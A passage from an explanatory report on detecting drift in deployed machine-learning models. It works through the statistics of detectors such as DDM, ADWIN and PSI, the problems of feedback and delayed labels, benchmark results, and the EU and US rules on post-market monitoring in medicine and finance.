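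The monitor detects drift sooner in the busy system, but the drift can still do more harm there. Without a label delay, both systems make about 37 extra errors (2% of 1,850) before the test has enough cases. With a 30-day delay, the small system makes about 67 and the busy one about 6,000, because the busy system makes 10,000 predictions a day while waiting for labels. If its staff can label only 50 cases a day, the test takes 37 days to get enough cases even when each label is immediate, and the system makes about 7,400 extra errors in the meantime.

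Monitors need far more traffic when the outcome they track is rare. Detecting a fall in a fraud model's recall from 80% to 70% takes about 137 confirmed frauds. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, it takes about 68,500 payments to collect that many. A company with 180,000 payments a day reaches that total in about nine hours, while one with 1,000 a day needs more than two months.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how late labels affected a detector he had designed. The detector detected a change in P(Y | X) after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, after 2,300 when they came 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. Late labels did not slow detection of a change in the inputs alone, because it needs no labels.

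### Two detectors that watch errors

The formula for n assumes the team knows when to start counting. Nobody knows when a change will come, so a detector has to check for one continuously.

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the best-known detectors, DDM, in 2004. After i labelled cases, DDM calculates the model's error rate so far, p_i, and the typical random variation in that rate, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It remembers the values from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min. It then compares the current sum with two levels:

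- warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

If the sum reaches the drift level, the program trains a new model using only the cases since the warning. If the sum falls back after a warning, the program treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

For example, after 10,000 cases with a steady error rate of 10%, s_min is 0.3 percentage points and the drift level is 10.9%. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the overall rate reaches 10.6% after about 640 more cases, and adding 0.3 points takes it to the drift level. Because the overall rate averages the whole history, the longer the model has been stable, the more new cases DDM needs to detect a change.

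ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this problem by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and tries out ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it drops the oldest results and repeats the comparison. Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets how readily it raises a false alarm. The cases that remain can also serve as the model's training window.

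The table shows how many cases each detector needs after a change if errors arrive exactly at their average rate. The error rate starts at 10%, and δ is 0.002.

| Stable cases before the change | DDM, rise to 20% | ADWIN, rise to 20% | DDM, rise to 12% | ADWIN, rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 4,200 | Not detected | Not detected |
| 10,000 | 640 | 920 | 4,800 | Not detected |
| 100,000 | 1,900 | 970 | 10,700 | 32,000 |

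After a long history, ADWIN detects the large rise sooner than DDM. The small rise is hard for both to detect, and after a short history neither can distinguish it from noise. A more sensitive version of ADWIN's formula, which accounts for the variance of the results, cuts the 32,000 cases to about 10,700, still almost six times the 1,850 that a single planned test would need.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM mainly on artificial streams with 1,000 cases between changes. Many of these changes reversed the correct answers completely. On one stream, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. It helped a simpler model, the perceptron, much less. DDM is fastest at detecting large changes after short histories, so these results don't show how well it would handle a small change after a stable year.

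DDM also raised no false alarms on a census dataset that should contain no drift, but in Oda's tests it raised an alarm in 80% of the runs without drift. One likely reason for these false alarms is that DDM checks after every case and compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, which may have been low by chance.

### Checking continually

Repeating an ordinary statistical test as data accumulates makes a false alarm more likely. If a team adds a batch of labels each day and reruns a test at the 5% significance level on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten days is about 19%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate this problem and use tests that stay valid no matter how often the team checks.

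One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. The gambler starts with €1. Each error multiplies the money by 1.2, and each correct prediction multiplies it by about 0.978. If the error rate is 10%, the bets are fair, because 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 is about 1. The chance that the gambler ever reaches €20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a monitor can check the balance after every case and raise an alarm at €20. If the error rate is 12% from the start, the balance reaches €20 after about 1,400 cases on average.

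The gambler loses almost all the money during a long stable period. After 10,000 cases at an error rate of 10%, the balance is typically about two billionths of a euro. If the error rate then rises to 12%, it takes another 9,500 cases to get back to €1. The usual remedy is to start new bets as time passes, for example by resetting the balance to €1 whenever it falls lower. A false alarm will then happen eventually, so the guarantee is about the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

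Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every case. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases, though the real figure is usually much higher. To guarantee an average of 100 days at 10,000 labels a day, δ must be one in a million, so the gambler has to reach €1 million. The test then takes about 6,600 cases, or 16 hours, to detect the rise to 12%. At 50 labels a day, the same guarantee allows a δ of 1 in 5,000. The gambler then has to reach only €5,000, but this takes about 4,050 cases, or 81 days.

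Their main method also allows for uncertainty about how good the model was to begin with. It works as follows:

1. The team chooses a measure of error and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. From labelled test data, it calculates an upper limit for the model's original error rate.
3. After each new label or batch, it calculates a lower limit for the live error rate that holds at all times at once.
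4. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

In one simulation, 1,000 labelled test cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points in the second step. With that margin, a model with an original error rate of 10% would trigger an alarm only when the lower limit on its error rate passed 17.5%. The method therefore suits a team that wants few alarms and can tolerate a moderate decline. It requires labels, though they can arrive late.

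### Comparing inputs: the population stability index

Lenders have long used the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether new applicants resemble those on whom they built a model. The team divides an input or a score into B bins. If r_i is the share of the reference data in bin i and a_i is the share of the live data, then

PSI = Σ (a_i − r_i) × ln(a_i/r_i)

The PSI is zero if all the shares match. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that lenders use these limits without regard to how often they cause false alarms or misses.

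Both depend on volume. Even without drift, random variation makes the shares differ a little. With N reference cases and M live cases, the expected PSI is approximately

(B − 1)(1/N + 1/M)

The PSI divided by (1/N + 1/M) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which we can use to calculate the chance of a false alarm. The table uses 10 equal bins and 100,000 reference cases.

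| Live cases | Expected PSI without drift | Level with 5% false alarms | Chance of exceeding 0.1 without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Almost none |

Suppose a shop calculates the PSI every hour and raises an alarm at 0.1. At four in the morning, when it gets 100 orders an hour, about one check in three gives a false alarm. At midday, when it gets 10,000 orders an hour, it can miss a large change. If the customers in one bin double from 10% to 20% of the total and the other bins shrink in proportion, the PSI is only 0.08, which doesn't trigger the alarm even though it is about 80 times the value expected by chance.

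The shop could instead calculate the PSI after every 1,000 orders, so that 0.1 always means the same thing. It would then get a result every six minutes at midday but only every ten hours at night, and the night-time result would mix customers from different times of day. Alternatively, it could keep the hourly check and set the alarm level according to the number of orders. That alone isn't enough for very large samples, because even trivial changes exceed the 5% level, which is about 0.0002 for a million live cases.

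*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports that fixed limits on the population stability index (PSI) lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. It proposes a measure that sets the alarm level from the sample size, the number of bins and the amount of change the bank will tolerate.

The chi-square approximation also fails if bins are nearly empty. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) recommends merging bins or using a test that repeatedly shuffles the data if any bin has fewer than five expected cases. If a bin is empty in one of the two samples, the PSI is infinite.

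Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from one fixed census dataset, so there was no drift and every alarm was false. An alarm meant that any of the 14 inputs had a PSI above 0.2. Alarms occurred on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200.

These numbers are higher than the approximation predicts. With well-filled bins and independent inputs, we would expect alarms on about seven days at 100 cases and on less than one day at 150. The extra alarms probably come from inputs with rare values, which leave some bins almost empty.

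Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, because it raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. But 14 independent tests at the 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh's results are also the same with and without a correction for multiple tests, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases. The low alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that the test avoids false alarms without a correction.

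### When the model's decisions distort the evidence

All these detectors assume that the model's decisions don't affect the outcomes. In the earlier hospital example, follow-up care cut the share of high-risk patients who returned from 40% to 20%. A monitor with a 40% baseline needs only about 42 of these patients to signal that the model now overestimates their risk. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new outcomes, it may stop the follow-up care that lowered the return rate.

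Feedback can also hide a decline in a model's performance. Suppose a payment company blocks 200 payments a day, of which 160 are fraudulent. A new group of honest customers starts to resemble fraudsters, and the model blocks another 200 payments a day from them. Blocked payments never get labels, so the company's measured error rate on approved payments doesn't change. The company can see that blocks have doubled, but it can't tell whether the cause is a rise in fraud.

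The most reliable remedy is a randomized holdout, as in Manapat's method of letting a few suspicious payments through at random. If the company lets through 5% of the 200 payments it originally blocked each day, it gets ten outcomes a day. After two weeks, it has enough to notice if the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent falls from 80% to 70%. By then it will have let through about 100 frauds, and it still has to wait for cardholders to dispute them.

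A payment company can measure its losses from those frauds in money, but withholding follow-up in a hospital can harm patients. The hospital needs outcomes for about 190 high-risk patients who got no follow-up to detect a rise in their chance of returning from 40% to 50%. If follow-up halves the risk, withholding it from them causes between 38 and 48 avoidable returns. This is hard to justify if the staff know that follow-up works and have time for everyone. It's easier to defend if the benefit is in doubt, or if a staff shortage means some patients will go without anyway. In a shortage, choosing those patients at random provides the evidence without reducing the total amount of care, though it ignores differences in need. A sequential test can reduce the number of patients who go without follow-up by ending the holdout as soon as there is enough evidence.

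Causal weighting uses existing differences in treatment. Suppose 500 high-risk patients live alone and 500 live with family. Without follow-up, 50% of the first group and 30% of the second would return, or 40% overall. Staff follow up 80% of those who live alone and 40% of the others. Of the 400 patients without follow-up, 100 live alone and 300 live with family, and 140 of them return. This raw rate of 35% is too low because staff followed up a larger share of the patients at greater risk.

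To correct this, the analyst weights each untreated patient by 1 divided by that patient's probability of going without follow-up. Each patient who lives alone counts as 1/0.2, or five patients, and each of the others counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The weighted total is 400 returns among 1,000 patients, which gives the correct 40%. The weights add noise, so these 400 patients provide about as much information as 300 chosen at random.

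Weighting doesn't require anyone to withhold care, but it depends on two strong assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of going without follow-up, and the records must include everything that influenced both the staff's choice and the outcome. If nurses follow up patients who look unwell but don't record that they looked unwell, the weighted result is also wrong, and the error can't be detected from the data. A small holdout can check the weighting in a setting where missing follow-up does little harm.

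### How detectors perform on known drift

To count misses and false alarms, researchers need streams in which they know when the drift happened. Three comparisons from 2026 use such streams, created in different ways, and their results differ on which detectors are good.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tests 14 detectors on seven real datasets. The researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any drift, then added one change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six. A detection counted only if it came within a set number of cases of the end of the change, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

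The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect detector. It covers two kinds of sudden change. In the first, cases of one class are given the label of another class. In the second, the input columns switch places, as they might after a software error.

| Detector | Watches | Labels changed | Columns changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.37 | 0.61 |
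| STEPD | Errors | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| ABCD | Errors | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| DDM | Errors | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.00 | 0.98 |

ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, detected changes in the columns almost perfectly but was useless for detecting changes in the labels. Detectors that monitor errors could respond to both kinds of change, but even the best scored below 0.4 on the label change. Most did even worse on gradual drift. GMA, one of these detectors, caught at least 97% of the drifts, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false.

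Low precision is partly due to data volume, because false alarms tend to increase with the number of cases, whereas real drifts often depend on elapsed time. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 labels and a real drift occurs every 90 days. At 10,000 labels a day, the team gets 90 false alarms for each real drift. At 50 a day, it gets about one for every two drifts. A busy system therefore needs a much stricter setting, and it can use one without long detection delays because it collects evidence faster.

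Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN caught the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

They also found that a detector's results depend heavily on the model whose errors it monitors. On one artificial stream, DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes model, and about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree that grows as data arrive. At 10,000 labels a day, that is about one false alarm every 24 days with naive Bayes and about seven a day with the tree. DDM also missed 70% of the drifts with naive Bayes and 40% with the tree.

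Oda's comparison used four kinds of artificial stream, with ten runs of each. ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts on one kind of stream. DDM missed only 5% of drifts overall but often raised false alarms, and no setting Oda tried stopped them. Page-Hinkley also missed 5% and raised false alarms in 13% of runs. When Oda made it strict enough to avoid all false alarms on streams without drift, it missed every drift on one kind of stream.

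Page-Hinkley therefore does fairly well in two of the comparisons and is among the worst in the third, even after tuning. The comparisons use different streams, models and time limits for detection, so a team can't just pick the winner of a published ranking. It can learn more by adding artificial changes to its own past data and testing detectors there, with labels arriving as late as they do in practice, whereas all three main comparisons supply them immediately.

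### Whether harmless drift should raise an alarm

Researchers disagree about when a monitor should raise an alarm. Some methods raise one whenever the data stop looking like a sample from a single unchanging distribution, and Vovk and colleagues proposed retraining at that point. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes that don't make the model substantially worse, because unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the same approach, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that benign shifts should not trigger costly intervention in systems that make decisions about risk.

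There is good evidence that many shifts are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a classifier on pictures of handwritten digits that they had blurred, overlaid with zigzags or moved to one side. Only moving the digits did enough harm to trigger an alarm consistently, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. With photographs of objects, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Dasari's result on card-fraud data, described earlier, also supports this.

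Oda measured the effect of unnecessary retraining. When only the inputs had changed, retraining after each alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. When the rule linking inputs to labels had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one kind of stream.

Oda's detector is designed to distinguish the two situations by training two classifiers to separate old cases from new ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the labels. If the labels don't improve the classification, P(Y | X) has probably not changed, and the detector reports a change in the inputs alone. If the old and new inputs barely overlap, it reports an inconclusive result. In 40 runs it made no false alarms and identified every drift correctly, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. It was slower than DDM, taking 500 to 1,650 cases compared with 21 to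 660. Oda designed both the detector and the test, and each stream contained only one clean change, so the detector may do less well on messier data.

The case for ignoring drift that seems harmless is weaker when labels arrive slowly. A lender that learns only after a year or more whether borrowers repay can't wait for proof of harm, and a change in its applicants may be its only early warning. An average error rate can also hide a harmful shift. If the error rate falls from 10% to 9% for nine-tenths of patients and rises from 10% to 19% for the rest, the overall rate stays at 10%.

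Much of the disagreement disappears if an alarm about inputs leads to an investigation instead of automatic retraining. Where experts can label cases by hand, checking about 90 recent ones is usually enough to tell whether the error rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. A lender can't do this, because no expert can know yet whether a new borrower will repay, so it has to decide from the inputs alone whether to tighten its lending rules.

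## Surveys and rules on monitoring in practice

Researchers have used published accounts of monitoring and interviews with engineers to study how many organisations use drift detectors and what their staff do when one raises an alarm, which tests of the detectors don't show. Neither the accounts nor the interviews give a reliable figure for how common monitoring is.

### What organisations report

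Naveed and colleagues reviewed 100 academic papers and 36 blogs, white papers and similar pieces. These cover accuracy and drift much more than fairness and other aspects of responsible use, and the tools for tracking accuracy and drift are more mature. There are few automated tools that a team can adapt to its own system, and the literature often leaves out the difficulties that practitioners face.

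This sample is biased towards monitoring, because teams without a monitor rarely write about not having one, while companies that sell monitoring software have good reason to publish. The review therefore helps readers find out which methods exist, but not how many organisations use them.

One earlier study that Naveed and colleagues cite combined a literature review with interviews and divided monitoring into five steps: define, measure, assess, act and control. Research on detectors mostly concerns measuring and assessing. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the later steps, based on interviews with 18 engineers who worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and financial services. The engineers described retraining models often, keeping an older model or some simple rules as a fallback, and growing tired of alerts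 because so many were false. Interviews are a good way to discover such habits, which official documents rarely mention, but interviews with 18 volunteers can't establish how common they are.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding supports. A study of how a model was built and launched may be published before there is much oversight to describe, and it may leave out routine committee work. A hospital whose data team checked the model every week could also be counted as having no such mechanism if clinicians had no formal role.

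There were also only 12 studies. Even if they were a random sample, finding none that reported a mechanism would be compatible with up to about 22% of all such studies reporting one. If only half of the hospitals that had a mechanism mentioned it, the true share of hospitals with one could be as high as 44%. The finding is still a reason for concern, because a hospital looking for a formal oversight system to copy would have found none described in these studies.

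There is also little evidence from before launch. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission. Lunde's searches could have missed unregistered or unpublished tests. If nobody has measured whether a device helps patients, monitoring can detect changes in its performance but can't show whether it was worth using.

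### Who can act on an alarm

When the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, it already had a committee overseeing such models. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, wants every hospital to decide who has the authority to pause a tool before the hospital introduces it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports his advice and distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

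Different people need to make these decisions. A nurse can disregard a single alert immediately. Suspending a tool across a unit overnight requires someone on duty who has the authority to do it without a meeting. Restarting the tool can wait for evidence, such as a week of scores that the hospital calculates but doesn't show to staff.

Schabacker also doubts that a nominal human check offers much protection, since a clinician may only glance at an X-ray that the software has already interpreted. Measuring how well such checks work takes effort. If a tool misreads 2% of X-rays and a second specialist rereads 1,000 of them, the specialist would find about 20 errors. If the original reviewers had caught ten of these, their true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%.

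Switching a model off also moves its work elsewhere. Suppose a payment company's model sends 26 payments a day to investigators, who can check 100. If the company replaces the model with hand-written rules that flag 300 a day, the load ratio, ρ, rises from 0.26 to 3. The company then has to find more investigators, loosen the rules or leave two-thirds of the flagged payments unchecked. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars fell back on stopping and waiting for a person, which worked badly once many cars needed help at the same time.

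Responding to alarms takes staff time. Suppose a hospital runs 20 models, and each model's monitor raises one false alarm every 100 days on average, for a total of 73 a year. If staff respond to each alarm by reviewing 90 recent cases at ten minutes a case, each alarm takes 15 hours and the total is about 1,100 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. If a laboratory starts reporting a common test in new units, all 20 monitors may raise an alarm on the same morning, creating 300 hours of reviews. Somebody who checked the incoming data first might find the shared cause within an hour.

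### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, though the credit-scoring entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the dates under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

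| Article | Duty | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Developers keep performance consistent and limit feedback loops | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations using a system monitor it, assign overseers and keep logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Providers collect and analyse performance data | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 72 of the act was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system, and the requirements a provider must check it against, don't apply until the later dates. Article 72 therefore probably has little practical effect before then.

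*Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developers must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and mitigate any such feedback loops that remain.

This may not cover every feedback loop. A bank might use a fixed model for three months and then replace it with one trained on the borrowers whom the first model accepted. Lawyers could argue about whether that system "continues to learn", but the effect on the data is the same as if it did. The 2026 regulation helps with detection by letting a wider range of organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, especially where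 outputs influence later inputs. It doesn't require them to carry out such checks.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The data can come from the organisations using the system or from other sources. The Commission's *Recital 155* presents this monitoring as a way to address risks from systems that keep learning after sale. However, the duty excludes sensitive operational data from police forces, which could include the patrol records needed to spot a runaway feedback loop. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. If it publishes them at the deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to apply them.

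Hospitals, banks and other users of high-risk AI systems must monitor them, keep logs for at least six months, and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. According to Mishcon's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the people who oversee a system need competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, they must also be able to stop it safely. Neither article sets a minimum number of staff, so an organisation could appoint a well-trained overseer who can't keep up with a surge in data.

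Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A change in the data doesn't end the exemption, so a lender could leave a 2027 model untouched for years while its applicants changed. The exemption also gives the lender a reason not to replace the model.

### The American approach

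In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would slow the retraining of AI devices, so a law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU act, changes that a provider planned at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

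Such a plan makes it easier to keep up with drift, but its tests can miss feedback. In the earlier hospital example, a model retrained on patients who had received follow-up care could pass an accuracy test on the latest records. But once the hospital installed that model, patients would no longer get the care that had made its predictions correct.

In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so they probably won't all have a full year of new data before 2028.

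Data from many hospitals should show where a device performs badly. They will be less useful for detecting slow drift, because a 12-month record contains each season only once. If a device's errors rise between January and July, nobody can tell from that record whether the errors will fall again by the next January.

ECRI has also extended its voluntary reporting network to AI tools. Like case reports, voluntary reports can reveal an unexpected kind of failure but not how often it happens.

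The FDA's approach may soon change. It has made guidance on AI a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It has also asked how to regulate devices that use generative AI and received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### What the rules ask and what monitors can measure

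California's new rules for robotaxis set a 30-second limit for answering calls from emergency services, which is easy to check. It is much harder to check whether a model performs "consistently", the term used in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in that article. In practice, results also depend on how the outcome is defined, as they did for sepsis at Mass General Brigham. A provider that changed definitions between two checks could hide a real decline or report a false one.

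Label delay also limits what an organisation can check. A lender that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum would usually have deleted them before it learned whether its borrowers had repaid. Banking rules may require it to keep records longer, but the AI Act's minimum does not guarantee that it can compare its predictions with repayments.

Incident reports can miss a decline in a model's performance. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for a model's stability or for differences between its training data and its current patients. Suppose a model used to catch 80 of a hospital's 100 sepsis cases a year and now catches 70. The ten additional missed cases look just like the earlier 20, so staff have no reason to report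 any of them as a malfunction, and the decline would show only in a count of all the cases.

Feedback is the hardest problem to check for, because ordinary performance data can't separate it from drift. Neither Article 15 nor Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a randomized holdout, so a provider could document its measures against feedback in detail without estimating how strong the feedback is.

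### Should monitoring be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory monitoring is that buyers can't easily judge a model and sellers have little reason to publicise its decline. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, argues that hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in many tools because the tools are a "black box". It wants standards that require vendors to measure performance, set thresholds for further evaluation and tell users the results. Its members would benefit from moving this work to vendors, but the argument still has merit because a vendor can combine data from many sites.

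The association also wants the FDA to exempt decision-support tools that the law doesn't count as medical devices. That legal exclusion depends on clinicians independently reviewing each recommendation, a kind of protection Schabacker questions. If reviewers mostly accept the software's recommendations, an exempt tool that drifts can do as much harm as a regulated one.

Businesses worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, doesn't oppose regulation in principle. It supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

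Cost is a stronger objection to monitoring at small sites. Suppose monitoring one model takes $50,000 of staff time a year, regardless of the hospital's size. That is 50 cents per patient at a hospital with 100,000 patients a year and $10 at one with 5,000. The small hospital also learns less from the same spending, because it has fewer cases on which to check the model.

The hospital association says that some rural hospitals lack the staff for ongoing checks and that many of them have not adopted AI tools. A duty to monitor each tool locally could further discourage them from adopting any. Rules proportionate to risk, which both the association and the EU act propose, don't solve this problem, because a small hospital may use a high-risk tool on very few patients.

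A vendor could reduce the cost by pooling data from, for example, 40 small hospitals of similar size. But if the share of sepsis cases caught fell from 60% to 30% at one of them, the combined figure would fall by less than one percentage point, so the small hospital still needs some checks of its own. Watching for missing inputs and sudden changes in the number of alerts needs no labels and little staff time, and somebody can investigate when either appears.

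Large academic centres, by contrast, often build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, for separate rules for such models. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. These centres have enough cases to check their models themselves, but a small hospital that adopted one of these models would again depend on evidence from elsewhere.

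Any of these arrangements also needs funding and enforcement. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026, and that patients and developers will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it. If regulators relax pre-approval tests and the monitoring doesn't happen, patients will be less protected than before.
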